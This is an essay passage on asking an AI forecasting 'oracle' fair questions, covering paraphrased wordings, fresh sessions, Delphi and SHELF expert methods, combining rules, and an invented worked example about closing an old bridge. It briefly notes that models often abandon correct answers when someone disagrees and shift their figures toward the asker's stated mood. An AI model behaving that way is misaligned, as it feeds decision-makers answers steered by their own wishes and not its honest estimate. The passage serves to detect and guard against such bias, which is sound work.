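The grading is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores tone separately from helpfulness and has models both praise and criticise each side. The clerk could also score tone separately if she wants prose from the oracle, because two replies can give the same figure in very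 different tones.

### Paraphrases and fresh sessions

Asking a question in several neutral paraphrases tests for wording effects that nobody thought to look for. As the variance calculation showed, asking once in each of five wordings can be more reliable than asking a hundred times in one. Most of the extra work is writing the paraphrases. The method typically fails when the paraphrases all share a loaded word or don't quite mean the same thing.

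A narrow spread of answers can be misleading, because the wording of the question may have caused it. *Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys* (Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 32,000 answers from people on forecasting panels and found that abstract language and long questions made the answers less extreme and less varied. If models behave similarly, a rewriter who replaces "Will the bridge fail?" with "To what extent might structural considerations affect continuity of service?" will get replies that agree closely but give the council little information.

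The paraphrases also all go to the same model, which may make the same mistake every time. Even human experts are far from independent. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites earlier work in which 93% of the expert panels examined had correlations of at least 0.67 between experts. Asking a second company's model would probably help more than adding a tenth paraphrase.

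Fresh sessions prevent one reply from influencing the next. The *Delphi method* does the opposite by having experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Delphi has a good record with people. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed earlier studies in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* and found that it beat a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies and lost in two. It beat ordinary group discussion in five and lost in one. But they found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured methods.

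Copying the feedback rounds would be risky. Feedback improves a panel's answer only if the members who are wrong change their answers more than those who are right, and models often give up correct answers when someone disagrees.

### The answer format and the combining rule

The order of questions and the choice of answer categories can affect the probabilities people give. O'Hagan asked people on his courses how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, and how likely that they had more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions, on average. In another exercise, people forecast how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. They gave "less than 60" a 7.7% chance when it was a single category, but a total of 10.4% when he split it in two. O'Hagan calls the second result suggestive because the sample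 was small.

Williams and colleagues give a more serious example. They asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten questions with known answers, to decide how much weight each specialist's forecasts should get. This is the *classical method*, or Cooke's method. The combined forecast is

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

where each *f* on the right is one expert's forecast, and the weights *w* add up to one and depend on how well each expert did on the known questions. One expert's weight came out as zero. But four of the questions had asked for a number out of 100,000 people instead of a percentage, and on those his or her answers were far from the others'. Without those four, the same expert would have had the largest weight of the three, 0.45. The choice of units had decided whose opinion counted.

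The same study compared this method with equal weights and with the *Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, or SHELF. In SHELF, experts first write down their estimates privately. They then discuss the reasons for their differences and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. SHELF did best on two of three measures, and Cooke's method did best on the third, the accuracy of the middle estimate. On that measure, equal weights did slightly worse than the best single expert. This is weak evidence because the study had only three experts and ten questions. SHELF also had an advantage because its discussion took place after everyone had already answered once. O'Hagan, who favours SHELF, accepts that nobody can say which of the leading protocols is most accurate.

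An asker can borrow the practice of testing experts on questions with known answers. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between two experts would take 1,546 judgements. No specialist would make that many, but an oracle could in an afternoon. It is harder to find enough old bridges whose fate the oracle hasn't already read about.

For most purposes, the clerk can ask for one whole-number percentage, take the median reply for each wording, and then take the median of those figures across the neutral wordings. If the medians for all the wordings, including the leaning pair, fall on the same side of the council's threshold, she reports the overall neutral median. If not, she reports that the answer depends on the wording. A bare percentage leaves out the oracle's reasons, so she may want to request them separately.

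The asker has to settle the list of wordings and how to average the answers before she sends any query. Otherwise, she could choose whichever average suited her, and someone who wanted no decision at all could add wordings so extreme that every answer seemed to depend on the wording.

### The report

The report gives the answer, the range of answers across wordings, the full text of every wording, and all the replies. Compiling these takes little work if the program has recorded the wordings and replies. Because readers may look only at the summary, the range belongs in the same sentence as the answer.

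SHELF uses printed templates for this purpose, but the resulting record can still be incomplete. In O'Hagan's exercise on illness in 2035, the group put the chance of a rise above 4% at 0.2, although only one of the five experts had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan questioned the figure and the experts explained why they were keeping it, but nobody wrote down their reasons. He concedes that a reader of the record "will rightly wonder" whether the result is defensible.

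### The old bridge, from start to finish

Suppose the council receives the resident's question, "Should the town close the dangerous old bridge?" It decides that it will close the bridge for the winter if the chance of a failure by 1 April is above 10%. If it closes the bridge and the chance that ten or more shops on the east bank shut within a year is above 50%, it will also pay for a shuttle bus. The clerk records the question and these two rules.

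An engineer from another town does the rewriting. He removes "dangerous" and the petition, keeps the inspector's report and the traffic counts, and writes two questions:

- If the town leaves the bridge open and makes no repairs, how likely is it that a main girder or part of the deck will give way before 1 April?
- If the bridge closes from December to March and the town provides no other transport, how likely is it that ten or more shops on the east bank will go out of business within a year?

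The conditions matter, because the council may act on the forecasts and so change what happens.

He writes three more neutral versions of each question, and the clerk adds the leaning pair to his first version. Six wordings, two questions and five fresh sessions for each make 60 queries. These are the middle replies, all invented:

| Wording | Bridge fails | Ten or more shops shut |
|---|---|---|
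| Neutral, version 1 | 28% | 42% |
| Neutral, version 2 | 31% | 58% |
| Neutral, version 3 | 30% | 45% |
| Neutral, version 4 | 33% | 61% |
| Version 1, council very worried | 37% | 66% |
| Version 1, council not at all worried | 24% | 35% |
| *Council's threshold* | *10%* | *50%* |

The median of the neutral replies about the bridge is 30.5%. Wording that reflected the council's mood moved the answer by 13 points, so the oracle can still be steered, but every wording gave a figure well above 10%. The clerk reports "about 30%, with a range of 24 to 37% across six wordings", and the council closes the bridge.

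For the shops, the middle of the neutral replies is 51.5%, just above the threshold. If the clerk had reported only that number, the town would have got a shuttle bus. But two of the four neutral wordings fell below 50%, and the leaning pair differed by 31 points, while repeated replies to the same wording rarely differed by more than 4. She therefore reported the result as "depends on the wording: 35 to 66%, with a threshold of 50%".

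The engineer then notices that versions 2 and 4 used the word "close", while versions 1 and 3 used "go out of business". A shop that moves across the river has closed but hasn't gone out of business, so the neutral versions differed slightly in meaning. The council should decide which of the two it cares about. But that wouldn't remove the problem, because the leaning pair differed only in the council's mood and the answers still fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

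The council needs better evidence about the shops. It could ask them how much trade they lost when roadworks last closed the bridge, add the figures to the question, and record a second run. Until then, the council has to decide about the bus without the oracle's help.
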